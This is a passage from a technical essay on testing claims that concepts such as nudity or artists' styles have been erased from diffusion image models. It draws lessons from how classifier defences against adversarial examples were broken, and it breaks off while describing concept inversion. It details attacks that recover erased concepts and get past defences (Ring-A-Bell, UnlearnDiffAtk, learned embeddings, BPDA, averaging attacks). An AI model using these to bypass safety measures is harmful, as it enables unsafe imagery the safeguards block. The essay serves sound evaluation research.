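# Adaptive attack standards for claims that a concept has been erased from an image model

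## What concept erasure claims and how an attack tests it

Concept erasure methods change a text-to-image model to stop it from producing a chosen concept. The concept can be an artist's style, a real person's face, a class of object or a kind of unsafe image such as nudity. Some methods edit the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and others change how the model runs. Filters are different because they block prompts or discard finished pictures without changing the model or how it runs.

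Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, an image model with public code and weights. Its first version came with a filter for explicit images, which anyone with the code could switch off. Version 2.0 was instead trained on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours and only partly worked. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts through both models, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name and brief retraining. They wrote that it removes a concept permanently and that even a user with the weights cannot get round it. This is a much broader claim than a reduction in explicit images on those 4,703 prompts, so testing it requires more than a list of prompts.

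### How a prompt becomes an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, called its embedding. The denoising network, or denoiser, uses the embedding to generate a latent.

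In training, the developers take the latent of a captioned image, add random noise to it, and adjust the network until it predicts that noise well from the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption. Image generation starts from pure noise. At each of some tens of steps, the network predicts the noise in the current latent and the sampler subtracts part of it. The autoencoder then expands the resulting clean latent into an image. A random seed fixes the starting noise, so one prompt gives a different picture with each seed. The prompt affects every step through the network's cross-attention layers, where each region of the latent takes up information from the prompt's vectors.

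One more ingredient matters for erasure. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without the condition, by blanking it out at random during training. At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t,c,t) = \epsilon(z_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon(z_t,t)]$$

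Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$ and $c$ is the encoded prompt. The term $\epsilon(z_t,t)$ is the noise prediction with an empty prompt, and $\epsilon(z_t,c,t)$ is the prediction with the real one. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, so it works as a direction: towards images that fit these words. The guidance scale $\alpha$ sets how far to go. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives back the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it overshoots, which ties the image more closely to the prompt at some cost in variety. (Ho and Salimans wrote the same thing with a weight $w$, where $\alpha = 1 + w$.)

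### Where erasure acts

An erasure method can change the denoiser's weights, the text encoder or the sampling process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) groups about two dozen methods in roughly this way.

Erasure methods usually modify the denoiser. ESD retrains it by gradient descent. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new cross-attention matrices in one calculation, without training, so that they map the erased concept's words to the outputs that some other words used to produce.

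Editing the text encoder changes the vectors that a phrase is mapped to and can leave the denoiser unchanged. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that erasure withstands adversarial prompts better when it is trained into the text encoder than into the denoiser. Other image models built around the same encoder can also use the edited version.

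Methods that act on sampling leave the model's weights unchanged. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third noise prediction at each sampling step, made from a text description of the unwanted material. The sampler steers away from that prediction in the parts of the latent where the prompt would otherwise lead towards it. This needs no training, but whoever runs the model can leave out the extra term.

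### ESD's training target

ESD turns the guidance formula around and trains the result into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution they would like the erased model to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$P_0$ is the original model and $P_\theta$ the erased one. An image $x$ becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is. Rewritten in terms of noise predictions, this gives a target for training:

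$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_0(z_t,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_0(z_t,t)]$$

The bracketed term is the same direction as in the guidance formula, with a minus sign in front. In each training step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the two predictions combine to form the right-hand side. The training step updates the edited model's weights to bring its own prediction for the name closer to the right-hand side. Training needs no outside images because the original model's knowledge of the concept supplies the training signal.

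Suppose that, for one entry of the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the erased model's target for "Van Gogh" is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. At a guidance scale of 3, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. If the edit left the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, the erased model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 3 × (−0.3) = −0.7, so prompting with "Van Gogh" now moves the image away from the style.

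The training target specifies the model's prediction for only one input, the text $c$. Predictions for other inputs change only because they depend on the same weights, so the extent of those changes depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the rest of the denoiser and has a more global effect, which is why Gandikota and colleagues prefer it for erasing nudity. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) also describes an ESD loss for flow-matching models, a newer type that predicts a velocity instead of noise.

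### Suppression and removal

An ESD-x model with Van Gogh's style erased may produce a painting in no particular style when prompted with his name, but still produce his swirling skies from an input that doesn't contain the name. This model shows *suppression*, meaning that the concept no longer appears for the inputs tested, but not *removal*, which would mean that the model has lost the ability to produce the concept, whatever the input.

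This is consistent with what Gandikota and colleagues observed. They report that ESD-x erases the style specifically when Van Gogh's name is in the prompt, and they count that as an advantage because other painters' styles survive the edit. The problem is the word "permanently". In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) suspected that erasure methods were in effect filtering inputs. They recovered erased styles, including Van Gogh's, by learning a new word embedding without changing the model's weights. The stronger wording persists even in Kim and Qi's survey, which has a whole section on attacks but describes ESD's training as ensuring that erased concepts "remain irrecoverable".

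The output for a prompt that names a concept cannot show whether an erased model has lost its knowledge of the concept or only the link from the name to that knowledge. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that a diffusion model given a meaningless string of letters still produces a coherent picture. A model with no knowledge of dogs would therefore respond to the prompt "dog" with a coherent picture of something else. A model that still has that knowledge, but has lost the link from the word to it, would do the same.

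Suppression can still be useful. If a company runs the model on its own servers and customers can only enter ordinary text prompts, preventing those prompts from producing the concept may be enough. This argument is much weaker once the weights are public.

### The threat model and the attack success rate

A threat model, a term from computer security, sets limits on an attacker by stating what they know, what they can access and change, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs, argues that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Erasure claims have the same problem. An attacker with no limits could retrain the erased model on a few hundred Van Gogh paintings and recover the style, but this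 would reveal little about the defence.

Pham and colleagues specify in advance that their attacker may not modify the erased model's weights. The attacker does have access to the weights, knows which erasure method was used, and has some example images of the concept and a moderately large amount of computing power. This is a fair match for ESD's claim, which expressly covers users with access to the parameters, but would be a poor match for a claim limited to typed prompts on a closed service. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, an attack outside the stated threat model can be useful research but does not count as a break.

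The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test items for which a detector finds the erased concept in the output:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{test items in which the detector finds the concept}}{\text{all test items}}$$

For an erased model, a lower attack success rate (ASR) is better. The ASR depends on the detector, what counts as an item, and how many tries the attack gets, so ASRs from different papers are often not comparable.

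### Four strengths of test

The weakest test is a *fixed prompt set*, which people wrote or collected without reference to the erased model. One example is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues drew from real users' prompts and that Gandikota and colleagues used. I2P is harder than it sounds, since many of its prompts never mention the unwanted content. But every model gets the same prompts, so the test isn't adapted to what a particular eraser did.

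*Transferred prompts* come from an attack on another model. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs only a text encoder. It takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, subtracts their embeddings and averages the differences to get a vector that represents the concept. It then adds that vector to the embedding of a harmless prompt and searches for a string of tokens (the word pieces an encoder reads) that encodes to nearly the same place. The attack doesn't use the erased model until the prompts are finished, so a success shows that someone who has never seen the model's weights can still generate the concept.

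*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same erased models with ordinary prompts and with Ring-A-Bell prompts. The erased concepts were ten everyday object classes. The figures are the share of images in which an object detector found the erased class.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Transferred prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
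| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The three erasers perform broadly alike on ordinary prompts. On transferred prompts, ESD's rate more than doubles and UCE's doubles, while the rate for Receler, whose training already includes adversarial prompts, does not change. Receler's 14.8% does not measure its resistance to a determined attacker, because nobody targeted Receler when searching for these prompts.

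A *standard white-box attack* searches on the erased model itself, using its weights and gradients. UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), adds noise to an image that shows the concept, then looks for a few tokens to put in front of the prompt so that the erased model predicts that noise as accurately as possible. If the prediction is accurate, the prompt works as a description of the image for that model, and generating from it will often bring the concept back. A success shows that at least one prompt a user could type still produces the concept.

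An evaluation that uses only one white-box attack can miss most of what is recoverable from an erased model. Lu and colleagues tested models erased with UCE, averaging results over ten objects and three art styles. A classifier recognised the concept in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts. With access to the weights, UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 26.8%, and an embedding learned on the erased model raised it to 71.2%.

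The strongest test is an *adaptive attack*, which is designed after the defence is fully specified and uses knowledge of how that defence works. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. UnlearnDiffAtk's objective has the same form whichever eraser it faces, with no term for what the eraser changed. If a defence retrains only the text encoder, a token search has to pass through that hardened encoder and may well fail there. An adaptive attacker with the same white-box access would skip the encoder and feed vectors directly to the denoiser, whose weights the defence never changed.

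Experience with image classifiers suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen published defences they examined. Each defence was claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, and nearly all had been evaluated with tests labelled adaptive. A common fault in these tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Adaptive attacks do not have to use gradients, and for some defences, attacks that only query the model and observe its outputs worked better.

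### What a success or a failure proves

A claim of removal covers every input the threat model allows, so a single input that brings the concept back refutes it. An attack success rate of 5% therefore refutes the claim as surely as one of 95%, provided the successes are real and not detector errors, although the practical risk may differ greatly.

The concept must also come from the model and not from the attack. Weng and colleagues also tested an attack that starts generation from noise computed backwards from a picture of the concept. With an empty prompt, models erased without adversarial training reproduced the concept in over 90% of images, but the starting noise carries information about the picture. A negative control addresses this by running the same attack on a model that never learned the concept. Pham and colleagues did this on a small scale for learned embeddings. They trained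 two models on handwritten digits, left one digit out of the second model's training data, and found that the embedding method worked much worse for the missing digit.

Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because proving it requires showing that no attack works, and a test suite contains only some attacks. Adding more random tests helps little. By their arithmetic, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker searching on purpose may find the failure directly. Ten thousand images without the concept, generated from fixed prompts, are therefore evidence that the model suppresses the concept on similar prompts, but almost no evidence that the concept has been removed. A failed adaptive attack is much stronger evidence if the attackers understood the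 defence and had the time and computing power to revise their approach, but only for the kinds of input they searched.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) test an erased model by adding directions taken from the original model to its internal activations. They state that a null result holds only for the direction and dose they tried. This caveat matters for Van Gogh's style, which their probe brought back in just 12% of test images on an ESD-x model and in none on an ESD-u model. Pham and colleagues had already recovered the style from an ESD-x model with a learned word, so the 12% figure alone does not show that little of the style was left.

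## How defences against adversarial examples were broken, and the rules that followed

The rules for adaptive attacks come from research on image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed, in a way a person would barely notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A defence changes the classifier, or its training, to prevent this.

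The attacker starts from an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for a nearby image $x'$ that the classifier puts in another class. "Nearby" usually means that no colour value differs by more than a limit $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, which means that each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. True robust accuracy is the accuracy under the best possible attack, and nobody can compute it exactly for networks of a useful size. Every figure from an actual attack is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

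Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, a measure $L$ of the classifier's error. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change would increase the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack, repeats one step:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction for each colour value, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj moves any value past the limit back to it. PGD depends on an informative gradient. If a defence only spoils the gradient, PGD fails, but the adversarial examples still exist and another search may find them.

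In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, a general-purpose defence, with more powerful attacks. They urged later defenders to run a powerful attack directly on the defended model, and to show that adversarial examples built on an undefended model do not also fool the defended one. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

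### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The papers proposing them argued that they were robust against an attacker with full access, but gave no mathematical proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design left the attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. One of the six was a detection method that its authors had not intended as a defence.

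The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below the claimed level.

A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker in several ways. Rounding colour values turns a smooth function into a staircase, whose slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. If a defence resizes each image at random, the gradient changes from run to run, so a single sample is unreliable. If a defence applies a network many times, feeding each output back in, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large as it is computed back through all those passes.

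### Two ways to recover a gradient

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass calculates the network's output from its input, and the backward pass goes from the output back to the input, multiplying the layers' slopes together. A single layer with zero slope therefore makes the whole gradient zero.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) keeps the real layer on the forward pass and puts a smooth substitute in its place on the backward pass. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and a defence $g$ rounds each one to the nearest quarter before passing the image to the classifier $f$. A value of 0.60 becomes 0.50, and so does 0.61, so the slope is zero. But $g(x)$ is close to $x$, and the slope of $x$ itself is 1. The attacker runs the rounded image through the classifier, computes the classifier's gradient at 0.50, and applies it to the original 0.60 as if rounding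 had a slope of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

If this gradient points to a higher value, the attacker raises 0.60 a little and repeats. The classifier's input stays the same until the value passes 0.625, when it rounds to 0.75 instead. The total change is just over 0.025, within the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The real rounding has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

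For randomised defences the remedy is to average, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the image, the attacker estimates the gradient of the average output from $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

At each step the attacker draws $n$ transformations, computes the gradient through each and moves the image in the average direction. Averaging favours changes that work in most positions, whereas the gradient from one draw may help only when the image lands in one corner of the frame. One of the ICLR defences rescaled and padded every image at random. Its developers dismissed an attack over many more of these random choices as computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. Athalye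 and colleagues used averaging to reduce that accuracy to 0%.

Thermometer encoding, another of the nine, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under white-box attack. BPDA cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to attack. The original results already included a sign that the white-box attack was weak, because adversarial examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one, had lowered accuracy further, to 67%.

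### The checks of 2019

An attacker who has more access, or who can change more, should never do worse. Several of the checks that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 follow from this, and Athalye and colleagues had already listed most of them as signs of a masked gradient:

- An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step.
- A larger limit on the change should raise the success rate, and with no limit it should reach 100%. If each colour value can move by half its range, any picture can become plain grey, and the classifier can only guess.
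- A white-box attack should beat attacks that only query the model, and also attacks transferred from another model.
- Random noise, with 10,000 or more tries per image, should succeed less often than the white-box attack.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack had stopped too early.

When one of these checks fails, the cause is usually a faulty attack, and the robust accuracy it produced is probably too high. Other checks test the attack separately from the defence. Evaluators should run it on a similar model without the defence, where it ought to succeed, and try any new attack on models already known to be weak. If the defence is randomised, they can fix the random choice, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

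Carlini and colleagues also warn against padding an evaluation with near-duplicate attacks. PGD and an older attack, the Basic Iterative Method, differ only in where they start, so running both adds little. Testing only with the attack used in adversarial training is worse, because the network may have learned to resist that attack and no other.

The attacker should also know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. A defence may keep such a secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Defenders should publish their code and the exact trained model, and report accuracy on ordinary images too, since a defence that ruins the classifier is of little use. When they cite earlier defences, they should give the accuracy that remained after later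 attacks. If a paper reported 99% and an attack has since reduced it to 80%, they should use 80% for comparison.

The first item on the checklist is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every check, and note that adversarial training, among the strongest defences known at the time, did not pass them all.

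### Thirteen defences and seven themes

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They state that almost all had undergone adaptive tests, which is a little generous, since by their own section-by-section account only ten had. The three papers without such analysis covered a sparse Fourier transform, a new training loss, and EMPIR, an ensemble of low-precision networks. A defence described as "broken" may still have an accuracy above zero, as some of the cases below show.

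Tramèr and colleagues broke these defences with existing techniques, which the original authors had used incorrectly. They group the failures under an overall rule, T0, and six themes, T1 to T6.

The first rule from Tramèr and colleagues, T0, is to keep the attack simple. One detector rejected an image if random noise changed the prediction too much, or if pushing the image into another class took too many steps. The original evaluation attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, which an optimiser was unlikely to satisfy all at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confidently misclassified image, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

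T1 is to attack the whole defence, or something close to it. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the network's outputs. The original evaluation ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at roughly 57%. When Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending, accuracy dropped to 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without the defence, so blending added only 1.4 percentage points.

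A complicated defence may depend on only a few of its parts, and under T2 the attacker finds and targets those parts. One generative classifier had three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. Only one of the four terms varied much between classes, and attacking that term alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%, though the detector still caught some of the attack images. On CIFAR-10, a simpler attack on the feature-extraction network got past both the classifier and the detector every time.

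T3 is to change the attacker's objective when the usual one makes the attack detectable. The Odds are Odd proposed a defence that measured how an image's class scores shifted under random noise, and claimed a detection rate of 71.4% against an attack combining PGD with averaging. The detector caught this attack because PGD pushes the classifier towards unusually high confidence in the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues kept the averaging but changed the objective to matching the scores of an ordinary image from another class, which reduced the detection rate to 0%.

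Under T4, a higher value of the attack's loss function should always mean a more successful attack. One defence had a detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the rest cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

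T5 is to try different ways of optimising the loss and to run them to convergence. An ensemble of deliberately diverse networks had a reported accuracy of 48.4% after only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, running for 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, also repeated, reduced it to 0%.

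Finally, under T6, adversarial training needs a strong adaptive attack of its own. ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its adversarially trained version kept 50% accuracy under the attack in the ME-Net paper, but only 32% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random masks. The same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used to train ME-Net was probably too weak to find the worst examples, so the network did not learn to resist them.

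### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) is a good case to follow in detail because its designers set out to destroy the gradient on purpose. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the function that a network applies to each layer's output. The usual function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Theirs keeps the $k$ largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero:

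$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a layer outputs (3.00, 2.00, 1.99, 0.50) and $k = 2$, the function passes on (3.00, 2.00, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.01, the function passes on (3.00, 0, 2.01, 0), which is a very different input for the next layer. This jump then causes more jumps in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that in wide layers such jumps lie close together, so even a small step from almost any image crosses one. They also argued that BPDA would fail, because they knew of no smooth substitute for the function and an attacker would need one in every layer, so the errors would accumulate.

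They ran several white-box attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without repeats, and a transfer attack built on a separately trained copy of the network. They considered the transfer attack the strongest black-box test available. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) rates it as weak and not adaptive, and Tramèr and colleagues agree, because two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if their training started from different random weights. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they are of little use for checking a claimed accuracy of 50% or lower. Nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended model directly.

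Tramèr and colleagues began with an ordinary PGD attack of 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the classifier's scores along a random direction away from an image. The curve had plateaus with jumps between them, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient on each plateau was correct but useless, because it held no information about the scores beyond the next jump.

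This suggested measuring the gradient over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, the attack estimated an average local gradient from 20,000 random perturbations, each about as large as the attacker was allowed to make. It reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, and that of the version without adversarial training from 13.1% to 0%.

Xiao and colleagues may have been right that k-WTA has no smooth substitute for BPDA to use. Tramèr and colleagues leave the existence of one as an exercise for the reader. Xiao and colleagues had defended against one known remedy for a bad gradient, but a form of averaging worked instead, even though k-WTA has no randomness to average over.

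### AutoAttack and the dispute over automation

Even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines had produced poor evaluations. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds.

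Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One uses the standard loss. The other uses a loss that does not change when all the class scores are multiplied by a constant. With the standard loss, such scaling can make the gradient vanish in ordinary computer arithmetic. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients.

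AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and the difference for that one was 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. This is strong evidence that a fixed suite of attacks would have caught many inflated claims. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, but say it is not the ultimate attack.

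A common test also makes results comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack for a public leaderboard, which is still the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). To keep the scores reliable, *RobustBench* had to exclude classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at the time of use. These features are close to the sources of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described, so the scores are reliable partly because the leaderboard leaves out defences that are difficult to evaluate.

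Tramèr and colleagues hold that no automated tool can evaluate a defence comprehensively, however sophisticated it is. For any given attack, they argue, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Four of their thirteen defences were also in the AutoAttack study, and in two cases AutoAttack only partly succeeded where they broke the defence completely. One of these was k-WTA. The two groups may not have tested the same trained model, since Croce and Hein list its claimed accuracy as 52.4% instead of 50.0%, but the gap is too large for that to matter much:

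| Test of k-WTA | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- |
| Xiao and colleagues' own evaluation | 50.0% or 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts | 7.40% |
| Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack | 0.16% |

The third row comes from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. They noticed that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did much better on this model than the white-box attacks, which is one of the warning signs from 2018 and 2019. They then added an automatic warning for this to AutoAttack, and they accept outsiders' results from adaptive attacks on the leaderboard.

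Adaptive attacks by experts are not always stronger than routine tests. For ME-Net with adversarial training, Croce and Hein's routine test reduced accuracy to 26.3%, while the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 32%, although here too the models may differ. An expert can miss something that a routine test would find, so there is good reason to run both.

Tramèr and colleagues accept existing attacks as a sanity check, and Croce and Hein claim little more for theirs, so the two sides disagree mainly about where the effort should go and how much passing a standard suite shows. The evidence favours Tramèr and colleagues on the value of a pass, because a good score may only mean that the defence has a weakness the suite does not cover. The same problem has since appeared with language models. In 2025, researchers using adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, most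 of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

### Where the comparison with erasure is inexact

An attacker on a classifier has to stay close to a given image. An attack on concept erasure has no original prompt to resemble, so the attacker can use any text, including nonsense. An evaluator therefore has to set other limits, such as how many tokens the attacker can use and whether they can enter vectors directly or control the starting noise.

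One of the most useful checks on an attack against a classifier is to run it without limits. It should always succeed, so a failure means the attack is faulty. The same check doesn't work on an image model after erasure, because an unlimited search over prompts should fail if the concept is really gone. It still works on the original model, where the attack should produce the concept easily.

Erased models are also harder to score than classifiers. A classifier's test images come with correct labels, so anyone can check its predictions. The score for an erased model depends on a detector, which is often itself an image classifier, so an attack optimised against the detector could produce adversarial examples for it instead of pictures of the concept.

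Classifier defences and concept erasure differ most in what is claimed. A classifier defence is meant to give correct answers for a defined set of inputs. A claim that a concept has been suppressed is similar, so the lessons about weak searches apply almost unchanged. A claim that the concept has been removed is about what the model can still do, and even a thorough search over prompts cannot establish it. *Position* (2025) makes a related argument that the security problems of language models and other generative models are less clearly defined than the problem of small changes to an image, and harder to solve and evaluate. Progress was slow even on small image changes, where everyone agreed on what counted as a success.

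## Seven erasure methods of 2023 and the attack that recovered their concepts

By September 2023, Pham and colleagues had found seven published methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion. They recovered erased concepts from all seven. Five edit the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia. The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), change only how the model samples.

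### What the developers claimed and tested

Gandikota and colleagues wrote on ESD's project page that the method "is not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights". Their evidence came mostly from prompts that named the concept. They used ESD to erase one class of object from each of ten models, then prompted each model with the name of its erased class. An image classifier recognised the class in 12.6% of the images, down from 78.2% before erasure. For artists' styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the artist. Pictures prompted with the artist's name averaged 3.21 when the original model made them and 1.12 when ESD-x did.

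In another test, Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. The researchers concluded that ESD responds to a phrase's meaning, not only its words. The drop supports this, but the tower still appeared about half as often as before.

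The other developers used similar tests. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, prompted UCE models with the same ten class names and reported an average of 2.6%. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained the model to treat a concept as a broader one, so that "Grumpy Cat" gives an ordinary cat. They tested it with the concept's name and small misspellings of it. A misspelling brought the concept back when they had edited only the word's embedding, but not when they had edited the cross-attention layers. They claimed only that the method stops a model from generating a concept "given its text condition", which is narrower than ESD's claim. Heng and Soh's *Selective Amnesia* (2023) divides the training data into a part to forget and a part to remember. It trains the model to draw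 substitutes for the first part, such as middle-aged people in place of a named actor, and penalises changes to weights that matter for the second.

The usual test for nudity was I2P. To build it, Schramowski and colleagues chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of unwanted content, including violence and self-harm. For each one, they took the prompts behind the 250 best-matching images on Lexica, an online collection of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Because the search compared the keywords with images, the prompts often look harmless, and an automatic text score rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Two image classifiers still flagged 39% of the pictures the unedited model made from them.

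ESD did well on I2P, reducing detections of nudity from 796 to 134.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) already had the idea behind the later attack in *Forget-Me-Not*. They considered deleting a concept's word from the model's vocabulary, but rejected this because the model would retain the concept and someone could learn a new word for it. They then learned such words on their own erased models to calculate a "memorization score", which measures the similarity between the learned word's encoding and that of the concept's name. They counted a drop in similarity as forgetting. For Van Gogh, it fell from 0.916 to 0.684. However, the similarity would also drop if the model could still produce the style, but from a word whose encoding was less like that of his name. Generating pictures from the learned word would have distinguished these two cases.

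### Concept inversion

Pham and colleagues turned word learning into an attack. They did not let the attack change the model's weights, because retraining on enough example pictures would trivially bring back an erased concept. The attack needs few pictures, which an image search can supply. They used 30 for an object, 25 for a face and six for a style.

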